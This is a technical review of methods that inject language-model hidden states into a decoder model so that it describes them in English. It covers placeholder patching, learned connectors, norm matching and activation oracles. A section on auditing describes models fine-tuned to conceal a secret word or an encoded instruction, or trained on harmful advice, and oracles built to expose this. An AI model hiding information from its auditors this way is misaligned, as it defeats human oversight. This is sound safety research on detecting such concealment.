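# Placeholder tokens and learned projections for feeding hidden states into a language-model decoder

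## Why a hidden state cannot simply be read as a token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state* or activation. Hidden states carry much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but a person looking at one sees only a few thousand numbers. Since 2024, researchers have used a second language model to read them. They put a hidden state from the *target model* into the input of a *decoder*, which writes about it in ordinary English. The decoder may be a copy of the target model (self-decoding) or a different model (cross-decoding).

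Two methods are commonly used to feed the vector into the decoder. The first puts a *placeholder token*, such as a question mark, in the decoder's prompt and writes the vector at that position almost unchanged. The second passes the vector through a *connector*, a trained map that turns it into something closer to the decoder's usual input. Language models that accept images also use connectors to take in the output of an image encoder.

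People mostly want such a decoder so that they can ask any question about a hidden state. The older tool, a linear probe, is a small classifier that detects a single property, so researchers have to train a new one for each property. Anthropic describes the hope as probes "on demand", which require only a written question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked their decoders for a secret word that a target model had learned to hint at but never state. Auditors often don't have a question yet, so in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder that describes the vector without being given one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared.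 In both uses, the output has to come from the vector and should add information beyond the input text. A decoder can also reconstruct the input text and answer from that (*text inversion*), in which case the researcher could have read the text instead.

### From token to hidden state

The first thing a language model does with a token is look it up. A table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the token "film" always fetches the same one, its *token embedding*. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total that the model keeps at each position. Every layer (or block) computes something from the total and adds the result back in. In the notation of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), with the intermediate sum written out:

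- h₀ = Embedding(x)
- aₗ = SelfAttentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))
- mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(hₗ + aₗ))
- hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Here is the whole path for one token:

```
token "."  ->  embedding table  ->  h0    token embedding
                                    |
                                    +  <- block output from Norm(h0)
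                                    |
                                    h1
                                    |
                                    +  <- block output from Norm(h1)
                                    :
                                    h18   hidden state, copied out here
                                    :
                                    h36   ->  scores for the next token
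```

The layer-18 vector over the full stop of a film review is the embedding of a full stop plus 36 additions, 18 from attention and 18 from MLPs. Those additions may contain information about the reviewer's verdict on the film, which the embedding did not.

Much of the trouble starts with *Norm*. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling the vector doesn't change the output, so what a block computes depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out.

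### Length, direction and width

A hidden state from the middle of a model usually has a much larger norm than a token embedding. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why. Suppose each of L layers adds an independent random vector of norm 1. The expected squared norm of the sum is L, so its norm is about √L. A later layer must add a vector of about that norm to change the sum substantially, so layer outputs grow, and the total grows with them. The total grows faster if the additions also point partly in its direction. In the experiments of *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a variant built to avoid this growth.

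An injected vector's length matters even though each block normalises its input, because the block's output is added to the unnormalised vector. Suppose an early block, trained on embeddings of length 1, adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the injected vector. The update turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 60 by only about one degree, so the longer vector passes through the early blocks nearly intact.

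Shrinking a hidden state to the length of an embedding is therefore not obviously the right fix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead insert the vector at the embedding layer with a length far above that of a typical embedding, roughly the 75th percentile of lengths at the layer it came from. They guess that the vector then persists until it reaches depths where the decoder's weights can use it, though they say they have not studied the mechanism carefully.

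The same constant can serve for most vectors from a given layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, in seven models, vector lengths vary little within a layer, so hidden states there differ mainly in direction. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare vectors in Gemma-3-27B that were much longer than the rest.

Direction is the harder problem. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared the last-layer hidden states of a small Llama model with its token embeddings and found two clearly separate clusters, with different means and variances. They also point out that the earliest normalisation weights were trained only on embeddings. To address the mismatch, they rebuild each hidden state as a weighted average of token embeddings, which guarantees that it lies among them but presumably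 loses any information such an average can't express. They measured the last layer, so we can't tell from their results how far a layer-18 vector would be from the embeddings.

A failed experiment suggests that correcting a vector's length is not enough. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an attempt to translate hidden states from one model and substitute them for another's. The translated vectors had an average length of about 0.85, while the receiving model's own averaged about 68.70. Rescaling them removed that mismatch but recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Most of the loss seems to have come from the vectors' direction or some other difference in distribution. However, the translation itself may have been poor, and the vectors replaced hidden states rather than embeddings.

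Width is a problem only in cross-decoding. The models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* have hidden states of 2,304 to 8,192 numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers cannot fit into a slot for 2,304, and rescaling it does not change how many numbers it has.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a plain copy of the target model, it produced nonsense. They attributed this to the copy never having received a mid-layer vector in place of a token embedding. Patchscopes and SelfIE, which insert vectors into a model without training it to read them, do sometimes produce usable text, but the problem is serious enough that most later work trains some part of the system.

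### One vector, two recipes

Suppose the target model has 36 layers and has just processed a film review. We keep one vector, v, from layer 18 at a token near the end of the review, and we want to answer the question "Is this review positive?" We adapted this example from Karvonen and colleagues.

With a placeholder, the decoder's prompt is:

> Layer 18: ? Is this review positive?

The first question mark is the placeholder. (The one at the end is ordinary punctuation, and the program leaves it alone.) The decoder starts on the prompt as usual. After its second block, the program stops at the placeholder's position, where the decoder has its own vector h, and changes it to

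h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is length. The fraction shrinks or stretches v to length 1, and the factor ‖h‖ then gives it the length of the vector already there. This is *norm matching*. If h has length 5 and v has length 60, v goes in at length 5, and if the two are at right angles the sum points exactly halfway between them. Putting v on top of h like this is *addition*. *Replacement* would throw h away and leave only the injected vector. From here on the decoder runs normally. Later positions can attend to the altered one, and with luck the next token is "Yes".

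Karvonen and colleagues only rescale the vector v, so the decoder has to adjust to it through training. They fine-tuned their open-weight decoders with *LoRA*, which freezes a model's large weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. The correction to a matrix W is a product BA of two thin matrices. At rank 64, the setting they used, B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers for a square W of width 4,096, compared with 16.8 million in W itself.

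The other recipe adjusts the vector to the decoder. Before the decoder runs, the program computes

z = Wv + b

with a trained matrix W and a trained vector b, and feeds z to the decoder in the place where a token embedding would go, followed by the embeddings of "Is this review positive?". Here z is a *soft token*: the decoder processes it just like a word, though it matches no word in the vocabulary. Soft tokens are older than this use of them. In prompt tuning, as *Program-as-Weights* (2026) summarises it, a model learns soft input embeddings for a task. Those stay fixed once training ends, whereas a connector computes a fresh soft token from every hidden state.

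Training W and b requires many vectors with known answers. For each vector, the program measures the probability the decoder gave to the correct answer, calculates how a small change in W and b would have raised it, and makes that change. The decoder can stay frozen throughout. W need not be square, so it can also connect models of different widths. For example, a matrix with 2,304 rows and 4,096 columns converts a vector from the larger model into one that fits the smaller.

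### Four choices, not one

These two methods make several different choices, and each choice can be changed without changing the others, so asking which method is better treats several separate questions as one.

In the example, the raw vector entered after the second block and the transformed one at the embedding layer, but it could have been the other way round. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to Claude Haiku 3.5, they replaced the activation at layer 0 with a vector scaled by a constant. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a connector, made up of a matrix and a bias, to map one model's hidden state to the injection layer of another model rather than to the embedding layer. Training the connector requires no questions or answers. Both models process the same text, and the connector learns to predict the second model's vector for a token from the first model's vector for that token.

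*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of maps from a hidden state to the decoder's input. The simplest is the identity, f(h) = h, which has nothing to learn. The most complex is a full matrix with a bias, which has 16.8 million parameters for a model of width 4,096. Between them are a single scale, αh, and a scale with a bias vector, αh + b, which has 4,097 parameters for the same model. "Raw" and "projected" describe the two ends of this range, and many methods in use fall between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a fixed constant, but they informally tried a learned matrix and bias, saw a small improvement, and weakly recommend it.

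Methods also differ in which weights they train. Pepper and colleagues train only the map and keep the model frozen, because the interpreter then stays identical to the model under study and because a map with few parameters has little capacity to learn plausible answers that ignore the vector. Others train only the decoder, or both the map and the decoder. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a connector and the decoder's LoRA weights and freezes the rest of the decoder.

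Finally, decoder designs differ in how many vectors they use. The number of *source vectors*, the hidden states taken from the target model, can differ from the number of *slots*, the decoder positions they fill. Karvonen and colleagues give each source vector its own slot and vary the number of vectors. The connector in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* spreads one source vector over K soft tokens. More source vectors provide more information but also more opportunity for text inversion. Given a vector for every token of the review, a decoder might rebuild "a dull, overlong film" and then judge the sentence. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues gave extra weight to single-vector examples in their classification training.

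A placeholder determines where a vector goes, and a connector determines how it is transformed beforehand, so a system can use both. Pepper and colleagues replace the embedding of a placeholder token with the output of their trained map. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) also combines the two, but its input is a dense embedding (one vector that summarises a whole item) instead of a hidden state. A two-layer MLP transforms this vector, and the result replaces the embedding of a special token in the prompt of a small language model.

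| Work | Where the vector enters | Map | Trained weights | Source vectors and slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, open-weight models | added after the second block | norm matching | LoRA in the decoder | one or many, a slot each |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | replaces a placeholder's embedding | fixed constant | decoder | one, in one slot |
| Pepper and colleagues | replaces a placeholder's embedding | from a single scale to a full matrix | map only | one, in one slot |
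| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | embedding layer | trained connector | connector and LoRA | one, in K slots |
| *Generative Embedding Benchmark* | replaces a placeholder's embedding | two-layer MLP | MLP and decoder | one, in one slot |

Any two rows of the table differ in at least two columns, so if one system outscores another, we can't tell from the scores alone which choice was responsible. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), for instance, varies the size of an MLP connector and the number of soft tokens it produces while holding the LoRA set-up fixed.

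## Writing a raw vector at a placeholder, with no training

In early 2024, two groups tried the simplest approach. Without training the decoder, they copied a hidden state from one run of a model, wrote it over a placeholder in another run, and let the model continue writing. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) defines the operation in general terms, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) develops one version for chat models.

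### The Patchscopes operation

A Patchscope needs two runs. In the first, a model M processes a source prompt S, and the program takes its hidden state h at position i and layer ℓ. In the second, a model M\* processes a target prompt T, and has a hidden state of its own, h̄, at position i\* and layer ℓ\*. The operation is

h̄ ← f(h)

where f maps vectors of M's width to vectors of M\*'s width. The second run then continues from layer ℓ\* with the new vector in place. Four settings (S, i, M, ℓ) pick out the vector to read, and five more (T, i\*, f, M\*, ℓ\*) determine how to read it. In the raw form, M\* is the same model as M and f is the identity. The definition also allows a trained f, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues used to read a small model with a larger one.

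In one of their runs, the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the model is Vicuna 13B, a chat model. The target prompt is a list of names with descriptions, ending in a placeholder:

> Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor, Samsung: …, x

1. The program runs the source prompt and copies the layer-6 vector at the last token of the name.
2. It applies f, which changes nothing here.
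3. It runs the target prompt up to layer 6.
4. It overwrites the layer-6 vector at "x" with the copy, runs the remaining layers, and lets the model continue the text.

The model went on to describe Diana as the first wife of Prince Charles. Given vectors from earlier layers, it produced "Country in the United Kingdom" for layers 1 and 2, and for layer 5 it described the title that a Prince of Wales's wife receives. The last token's vector seems to reflect "Wales" first, then "Princess of Wales", and the whole name only by layer 6.

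The target prompt never mentions Diana, so her identity must have come from the vector. The model also gave her dates, but the layers after the patch could have supplied those once the vector had identified her. A correct answer therefore shows that this model can get the information out of the vector using its remaining layers, which is weaker than showing that the vector stored it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues are careful about this distinction.

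Some older tools fit the same definition. The *logit lens*, for example, reads a mid-layer vector by applying the model's final output matrix to it, which amounts to patching the vector into the last layer. Because no layers remain, the lens can only score candidates for a single token. A Patchscope with an earlier target layer can produce whole sentences.

### What the Patchscopes experiments found

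The first experiment compared how well an untrained Patchscope, the logit lens and the tuned lens predict a model's next token from the hidden state at an intermediate layer. The tuned lens adds a trained matrix and bias for each layer. The Patchscope's target prompt was a list of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which makes the model likely to repeat whatever is at the placeholder. On 2,000 test texts and four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, the Patchscope did best from layer 10 upwards, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did poorly. Some of the advantage presumably comes from extra computation, because the patched vector still passes through the model's later layers, while the lenses skip them.

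The second experiment extracted facts about a subject, such as a country's currency, from the vector at the subject's last token. The researchers took sentences containing the subject from Wikipedia, patched the vector into a prompt such as "The largest city in x", and checked whether the next 20 tokens included the answer. They compared this method with a linear probe on twelve tasks, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six tasks and significantly less accurate on one.

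This comparison favours patching in two ways. The researchers counted an answer as correct if *any* target layer produced it, so the Patchscope had many attempts at each question and the probe had one. The probe also can't output an answer that was missing from its training examples. It scored 5.0% on company CEOs, against 47.8% for the Patchscope, but it had little chance because a company outside the training set will usually have a CEO outside it too. Tasks with a few recurring answers are a better test. The Patchscope still scored higher than the probe on the outside colour of fruit (71.0% against 35.5%) and on whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas (91.9% against 73.8%). Its weak results came mostly from late source layers, where the researchers suggest the vector has shifted towards predicting the next word.

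The third experiment repeated the Diana procedure with 200 well-known and 200 obscure names and compared the output with Wikipedia's descriptions. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell.

The fall probably doesn't mean the vectors lost the names. For "Paris Hilton", vectors from layers 5 and 6 gave "Socialite and television personality", but layer 7 gave "Placeholder for a variable or concept" and layer 10 gave "x is a placeholder". In this experiment, each vector was inserted at the same layer it came from, so inserting a layer-10 vector left the decoder's own vectors for the letter x in place at the layers below. The first new token comes from the patched position, but every later token can also attend to those leftover vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this *placeholder contamination*. Inserting the vector earlier reduces it. Pepper and colleagues point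 out that when they insert at the embedding layer, no layer processes the original placeholder, so the choice of token doesn't matter.

The last experiment used patching to repair wrong answers. Given "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model may know that the company is Microsoft and know who runs Microsoft, but still fail to combine the two facts. The researchers took the vector from the end of the phrase about the company and used it to replace the vector at the last token of "The current CEO of". Vicuna 13B then answered 50% of such questions correctly, compared with 19.57% with normal prompting and 35.71% when told to think step by step. Only 46 questions qualified for the test. The step-by-step figure must come from fewer, since no whole number out of 46 gives 35.71%. A patched answer again counted as correct if any combination of source and target layers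 worked, and the researchers already knew where to split each question. They present the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

### SelfIE

Chen and colleagues use chat models' ability to summarise a message on request. Their prompt has five placeholders where the user's message would be, and it starts the assistant's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", which the model then continues. They write the same source vector at all five placeholders, always at layer 3 of the decoder, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, whichever layer the vector came from.

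A fixed insertion layer only makes sense if vectors from different layers are in roughly the same format. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that they are, because every layer adds to the same running total. When they varied the insertion layer, layers below 20 (of the model's 80) generally gave the best accuracy. They suggest that a vector inserted later has too few layers left to affect the last token, where the model produces its answer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that in the related Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's addition becomes much smaller relative to the running total near the middle of the model and stays small until the last few layers. This may also contribute to the lower accuracy of later insertion.

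Chen and colleagues' main test of SelfIE used TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. The target model read a series of moves in a game, and the researchers took the vector at the last mention of an object, such as a wooden door. They then asked the decoder to choose between two states, such as open and closed. Over 3,400 test cases, SelfIE was right 60 to 80% of the time, with later source layers doing better. This was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, and SelfIE needed no examples. They describe the result as recovering 60 to 80% of the information about the object's state, which overstates it because guessing would be right about half the time. The upper end of the range is still well above chance.

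The 7-billion and 13-billion versions of the decoder were less accurate, mostly because they more often did not pick one of the two options as instructed. This happened in 27.17% of answers from the 7-billion version and 17.68% from the 13-billion version, against 3.84% from the largest model. Once Chen and colleagues dropped those answers, the three sizes performed about equally. An untrained decoder can evidently fail because it follows the prompt poorly, even when it can read the answer from the vector.

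The free-form descriptions are harder to assess. A decoder that has written "Mount Everest" may well continue "is a popular tourist attraction" whether or not the vector had anything to do with tourism. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word a relevancy score:

score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose "Mount" has probability 0.6 with the vector in place and 0.001 without it. Its score is 0.599, so the vector accounts for nearly all of its probability. The earlier words make "attraction" likely with or without the vector, so its score is close to zero. This means the score can miss information in the vector. Even if the vector did carry information about tourism, words already predictable from "Mount Everest" would score close to zero.

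An editing experiment gives better evidence that the descriptions track something real. Chen and colleagues told the model to value humans above aliens, then asked it to choose between them in various scenarios. They used SelfIE's descriptions to find a vector that the decoder described in terms of equality, and adjusted the weights of layer 6 to produce that vector. On 100 new scenarios, the share of answers that weighed humans and aliens equally rose from 0% to 96%. With randomly chosen vectors, the share reached only 1%.

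### Why the vector's length matters

The methods in the two papers have opposite problems. Inserting a vector at the layer it came from means its length is normal for that layer, but the placeholder's own vectors remain in the layers below. Inserting it near the bottom leaves few of those vectors in place, but the inserted vector is then longer than usual for that layer. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, vector length in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, so it doubles roughly every 16 layers.

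In *pre-norm* transformers, the usual design today, each block normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised total, so a longer vector is harder to turn. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) supplies a bound. Leaving aside the learned weights, a normalised vector of width d always has length √d, so a block's output can't be longer than some fixed B, however long its input x is. It follows that, if x is longer than B, one update can turn it through an angle of at most arcsin(B/‖x‖). (In real models normalisation removes the length only approximately, but model designers rely on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly shrinks its running total, which hardly affects what the blocks receive.)

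The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) point in the same direction, but the second is ten times as long. Suppose that a block adds the same perpendicular vector, (4, −3), to any input in that direction.

| | Short vector | Long vector |
|---|---|---|
| Written at the placeholder | (3, 4) | (30, 40) |
| First block's normalised input | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| First block's update | (4, −3) | (4, −3) |
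| New running total | (7, 1) | (34, 37) |
| Angle turned | 45° | 5.7° |
| Second block's normalised input | (1.40, 0.20) | (0.96, 1.04) |

The first block gives the same output for both vectors, but the second doesn't, because by then the difference in length has become a difference in direction. The rest of the prompt is affected in the same way, since attention also works on normalised vectors and only the placeholder's direction at each layer reaches other positions.

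Extra length therefore protects a vector from the early blocks, whose updates suit ordinary word embeddings better than mid-layer vectors, but it also prevents later blocks from adding much. An intermediate length should work best. We can't determine that length from this argument, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every vector, because the size and direction of the updates depend on the vector's direction.

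### Fluent text at the wrong scale

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) used a model to explain features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a network that breaks hidden states down into a large number of directions, called features, which ideally correspond to one concept each. To find out what a feature meant, they wrote its direction over the "X" in a question about the meaning of the word "X", at layer 2 of Gemma 2B. A direction has no set length, so they had to choose one, and the results were very sensitive to that choice. If the length was too low, the model gave a range of contradictory explanations, and if it was too high, the model gave generic text about a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific", though the text read like a definition in both cases.

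They looked for a way to pick the scale automatically. One candidate was the similarity between the feature and the decoder's layer-16 vector at the end of the prompt, but this kept rising after the explanations had become generic. Another was the entropy of the first word of the answer, which measures how uncertain the model is about that word. The entropy often had a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, and the best explanation was frequently at that minimum. However, the overall minimum was usually at a lower scale, sometimes at zero, where the vector is absent. A weighted combination of the two measures ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either did alone.

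It is harder to say whether the resulting explanations are good. The researchers compared them with labels that GPT-3.5 wrote from texts that activate each feature. They read both explanations in 100 cases where an automatic judge had classified the two as disagreeing. On a lenient standard, only the patched explanation was right in 33 cases, and only the GPT-3.5 label was right in 9. On a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. GPT-3.5 was already a weak model at the time, and the researchers were judging their own method, so I would conclude only that patching can compete with a cheap alternative.

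In the comments on *Self-explaining SAE features*, one reader noticed that explanations at high scales drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because of the "X", and got more consistent results with Gemma's token for unknown text. This looks like placeholder contamination again, since the vector is inserted at layer 2, slightly above the bottom of the model. Another reader asked about filling several placeholders, as SelfIE does, and a co-author of the post replied that, as far as they remembered, it hadn't helped much. A third reader suggested setting the vector's length to the average length of the other vectors in the prompt, which is close to the norm matching that Karvonen and colleagues later used.

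Pepper and colleagues (2026) give an example of how a wrong scale can affect a description. They had the untrained decoder describe one SAE feature from a Llama model at three scales. They scored each description by having a model write short texts that fit it and counting how many activated the feature.

| Scale | Description | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a small hill or mound of earth, possibly a burial site | 0% |
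| 2 | a device that detects an event and reports it, such as an alarm | 17% |
| 3 | a formal meeting or an official announcement | 3% |

The feature actually responds to code that handles events, such as a function that runs when someone clicks a button. Pepper and colleagues trained a small map that produced descriptions along those lines, which scored 98 to 100%. The description at scale 2 is arguably on the right track, but a reader couldn't tell from the text alone that it is better than the one about a burial mound. Pepper and colleagues chose this example because it was dramatic, but they also found that, across many features, the untrained method gave accurate descriptions at fewer of the six scales they tried than the trained map did.

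Researchers can test a description of an SAE feature by checking which texts activate the feature. There is no such test for a single hidden state from the middle of a conversation, so someone who generates six descriptions at six scales has little basis for choosing between them. But a hidden state, unlike a feature, has its own length, so it can be inserted unscaled at its original layer. This avoids choosing a scale but risks contamination. The clearest demonstrations of scale sensitivity use features, and they may exaggerate the problem for ordinary hidden states.

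### What raw patching is good for

Raw patching needs no training data, which matters most when nobody has labelled any vectors from the model. It doesn't change the weights, so the same model produces and describes the vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues say setup takes a few minutes with most interpretability software. Because the method runs on the model under study, they could explain Gemma 2B's features without paying for a larger model such as GPT-4.

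Because there is no training, the decoder also can't learn to favor answers that were common in a training set. It can still make things up from the prompt and its general knowledge, as the burial mound example shows. Untrained patching scores poorly against trained methods in the 2026 comparisons, but it is still reasonable to try first on a new model, especially for questions such as "which person is this?", where a wrong answer is easy to spot.

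## Training the decoder to read raw vectors

Untrained methods give the decoder a kind of input it has never received. Researchers can instead train the decoder to read this input. They still write raw vectors at placeholders, but they ask questions with known answers and adjust the decoder's weights until its answers match.

### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, defined the task of answering open-ended questions about hidden states and trained a decoder to do it. Nobody can label a vector's contents by looking at it, so they arranged the contents in advance. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message. They also gave the instruction to another language model, which generated questions about the assistant's behaviour, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their answers. The dataset has 16,732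 question-answer examples.

Pan and colleagues masked some of the vectors, because the ones over the instruction would make text inversion easy. In part of the data, the decoder gets only the vectors from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. The message doesn't mention pirates, but it comes after the instruction, so the target model's attention may have carried the instruction into those positions. Masking is a weaker safeguard when the reply's vectors are included, because a decoder that recovers "Arr, matey" from them can still answer from the text.

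The target model's vectors from layer 15 directly replace the decoder's own vectors at layer 0, at a row of question-mark tokens. Nearly all of the decoder's layers then process the inserted vectors, and training adjusts rank-32 LoRA weights so that the decoder can handle this unfamiliar input.

Pan and colleagues also tried other layers for reading and writing. Writing at layer 0 gave a loss of 1.013, and writing at layer 7 gave 1.017. This difference is tiny given how much the choice of layer affected the untrained methods. Training apparently lets a decoder read a vector at either layer.

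Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, reviewing this line of work, judge supervised fine-tuning substantially more effective than patching vectors into an off-the-shelf model.

### Adding instead of overwriting

Karvonen and colleagues built their Activation Oracles on LatentQA. An oracle's prompt has the form shown in the film-review example, with one question mark for each vector.

People often describe these oracles as overwriting the placeholder, which is what Patchscopes and LatentQA do. The open-weight oracles don't. They add the vector to the one already there, as Anthropic also states in its summary of the work. The addition happens after the decoder's second block, with the norm-matching formula given earlier:

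h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Take h = (3, 4) for the decoder's vector at the question mark and v = (0, 50) for the target model's. The length of h is 5, and v shrunk to length 1 is (0, 1), so

h′ = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9)

Replacement would leave (0, 50), which is ten times as long as the vector it displaced and keeps no trace of it.

The formula ignores the length of v, so (0, 500) and (0, 0.5) would also give (3, 9). Karvonen and colleagues wanted this because they planned to feed several kinds of vectors into the oracle, including vectors from several layers, SAE features, and differences between two models' vectors, which all differ in length. However, any information in the length is lost, and a difference vector that is mostly noise enters at the same strength as a meaningful one.

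Addition leaves the question mark's own vector, h, in the sum, which could cause the placeholder contamination seen in Patchscopes. This should be less of a problem for a trained decoder. The question mark follows nearly the same few words in every prompt, so h varies little and the LoRA weights can learn to discount it.

### Why they gave up replacement

Karvonen and colleagues first used replacement, but over the course of training, the decoder's own vectors at the placeholders became far too long at the injection point. Their length grew 20-fold with injection at layer 0 (the output of the first block). With injection at layer 1 (the output of the second block), it grew 100,000-fold, and this happened in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The researchers then switched to norm-matched addition.

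They don't explain the growth, but there is a plausible cause if their version of replacement already matched lengths. The injected vector would then be ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖, which depends on h only through its length. Training could make the injected vector longer by making h longer, and the later blocks disturb a longer vector less. In the example, a 20-fold increase would turn h into (60, 80), and v would go in as (0, 100) instead of (0, 5). However, lengthening h also lengthens the sum under addition, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

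Their case for addition rests on this instability rather than on a comparison of scores, and replacement does work in other set-ups. For example, the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle replaces the vector at layer 0 with one of constant scale. Lengthening h therefore can't lengthen the injected vector, and the incentive I described would be absent. This oracle is trained by full fine-tuning, which updates all the decoder's weights instead of training a LoRA correction. It also did better than the open-weight oracles on PersonaQA, a test of facts about invented people. But it reads a different target model, and its training differs in several other ways, so we can infer little about replacement from this result.

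The choice of injection layer has somewhat better evidence. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that a vector would be easier to integrate with LoRA if it entered a little further from the embeddings. On Llama-3.3-70B, injecting at layer 1 gave about 10% lower training loss than injecting at layer 0, and the layer-0 oracle scored 1 to 11% lower on three evaluation tasks. On Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both layers gave about the same training loss, and the researchers didn't run the evaluations. They used layer 1 everywhere but acknowledge that the choice may not matter for some models.

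I doubt that this result conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that layer 0 was best. Their margin was very small, and they compared layer 0 with deeper layers under a different injection method.

### What the oracles train on

The training set has about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the decoder must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt, from Pan and colleagues' data | 64,000 | a free-form answer, such as a description of the assistant's tone |
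| Classification, from seven existing datasets | 336,000 | yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | the text just before or just after the vectors |

Context prediction is the largest part of the training because it needs no labels. The vectors can come from any stretch of text, and the decoder learns to predict the neighbouring words. It never has to output the words at the vectors' own positions, so it can't succeed just by turning each vector back into its token.

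The vectors come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model. The decoder is the same model with LoRA weights attached. To obtain a vector, the program switches off the LoRA weights, which restores the original target model, and runs the text through it. It then switches the weights back on to train the decoder. This avoids storing millions of vectors. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200.

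Both the variety and the quantity of training examples seem to matter. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues trained two decoders on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on system-prompt questions and classification, while 60% of the other's examples were context prediction. The second did better on most measures, although it had seen far fewer questions with answers. A decoder trained on the full set of one million examples did better still.

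A decoder trained only on the system-prompt questions was roughly as good as the best earlier interpretability methods at extracting secrets from Gemma and Llama models. But its results were sensitive to the learning rate (the size of the training steps). On a task about guessing the user's gender, it scored 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at the second best. The decoder trained on the full mixture gave fairly stable results at every rate except the highest.

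### Results on auditing tasks

The main tests measure whether an oracle can find something that a model has learned to conceal. They are hard partly because the oracles were trained only on vectors from the original models, while the tests use fine-tuned copies. The prompts also don't contain the secret, so recovering the prompt isn't enough.

In the Taboo task, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without stating it. The researchers demanded the word from each copy, collected vectors while it processed the demand, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time when given vectors for the whole prompt, and more often when given a single well-chosen vector. The best earlier method that looks inside the model, based on the logit lens, was right 4% of the time.

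The margin was smaller on the Secret Side Constraint task, in which Llama-3.3-70B receives an encoded instruction and follows it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. Plain prompting beat both, because a prompt that begins to state the secret can get the model to complete it. On the other two secret-keeping tasks, the oracle matched or beat such prompting.

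These comparisons slightly favor the oracle, because the researchers wrote two questions for each task and reported the better one. But they chose it on separate validation prompts, and the rival methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each task. I don't think the choice of question can explain the gap on Taboo.

In the fourth task, norm matching made it possible to give the oracle difference vectors, which it had not been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same harmless request for a joke and subtracted one set of vectors from the other. The formula scaled each difference vector to a normal length without any tuning. An auditing agent read the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models, and guessed the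 subject of the fine-tuning.

It scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as with the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that needs about 100 trial runs to set its strength. A score of 2 means that the agent roughly identified the topic, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was bad. A higher score may not have been attainable, because only one of the six models showed much misbehaviour outside its topic.

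The oracles also make frequent mistakes. They were never trained to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when the vector doesn't support one.

### A stronger injection

Hallucinated and vague answers were the main targets of Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They kept injection by norm-matched addition after the second block but doubled the added term:

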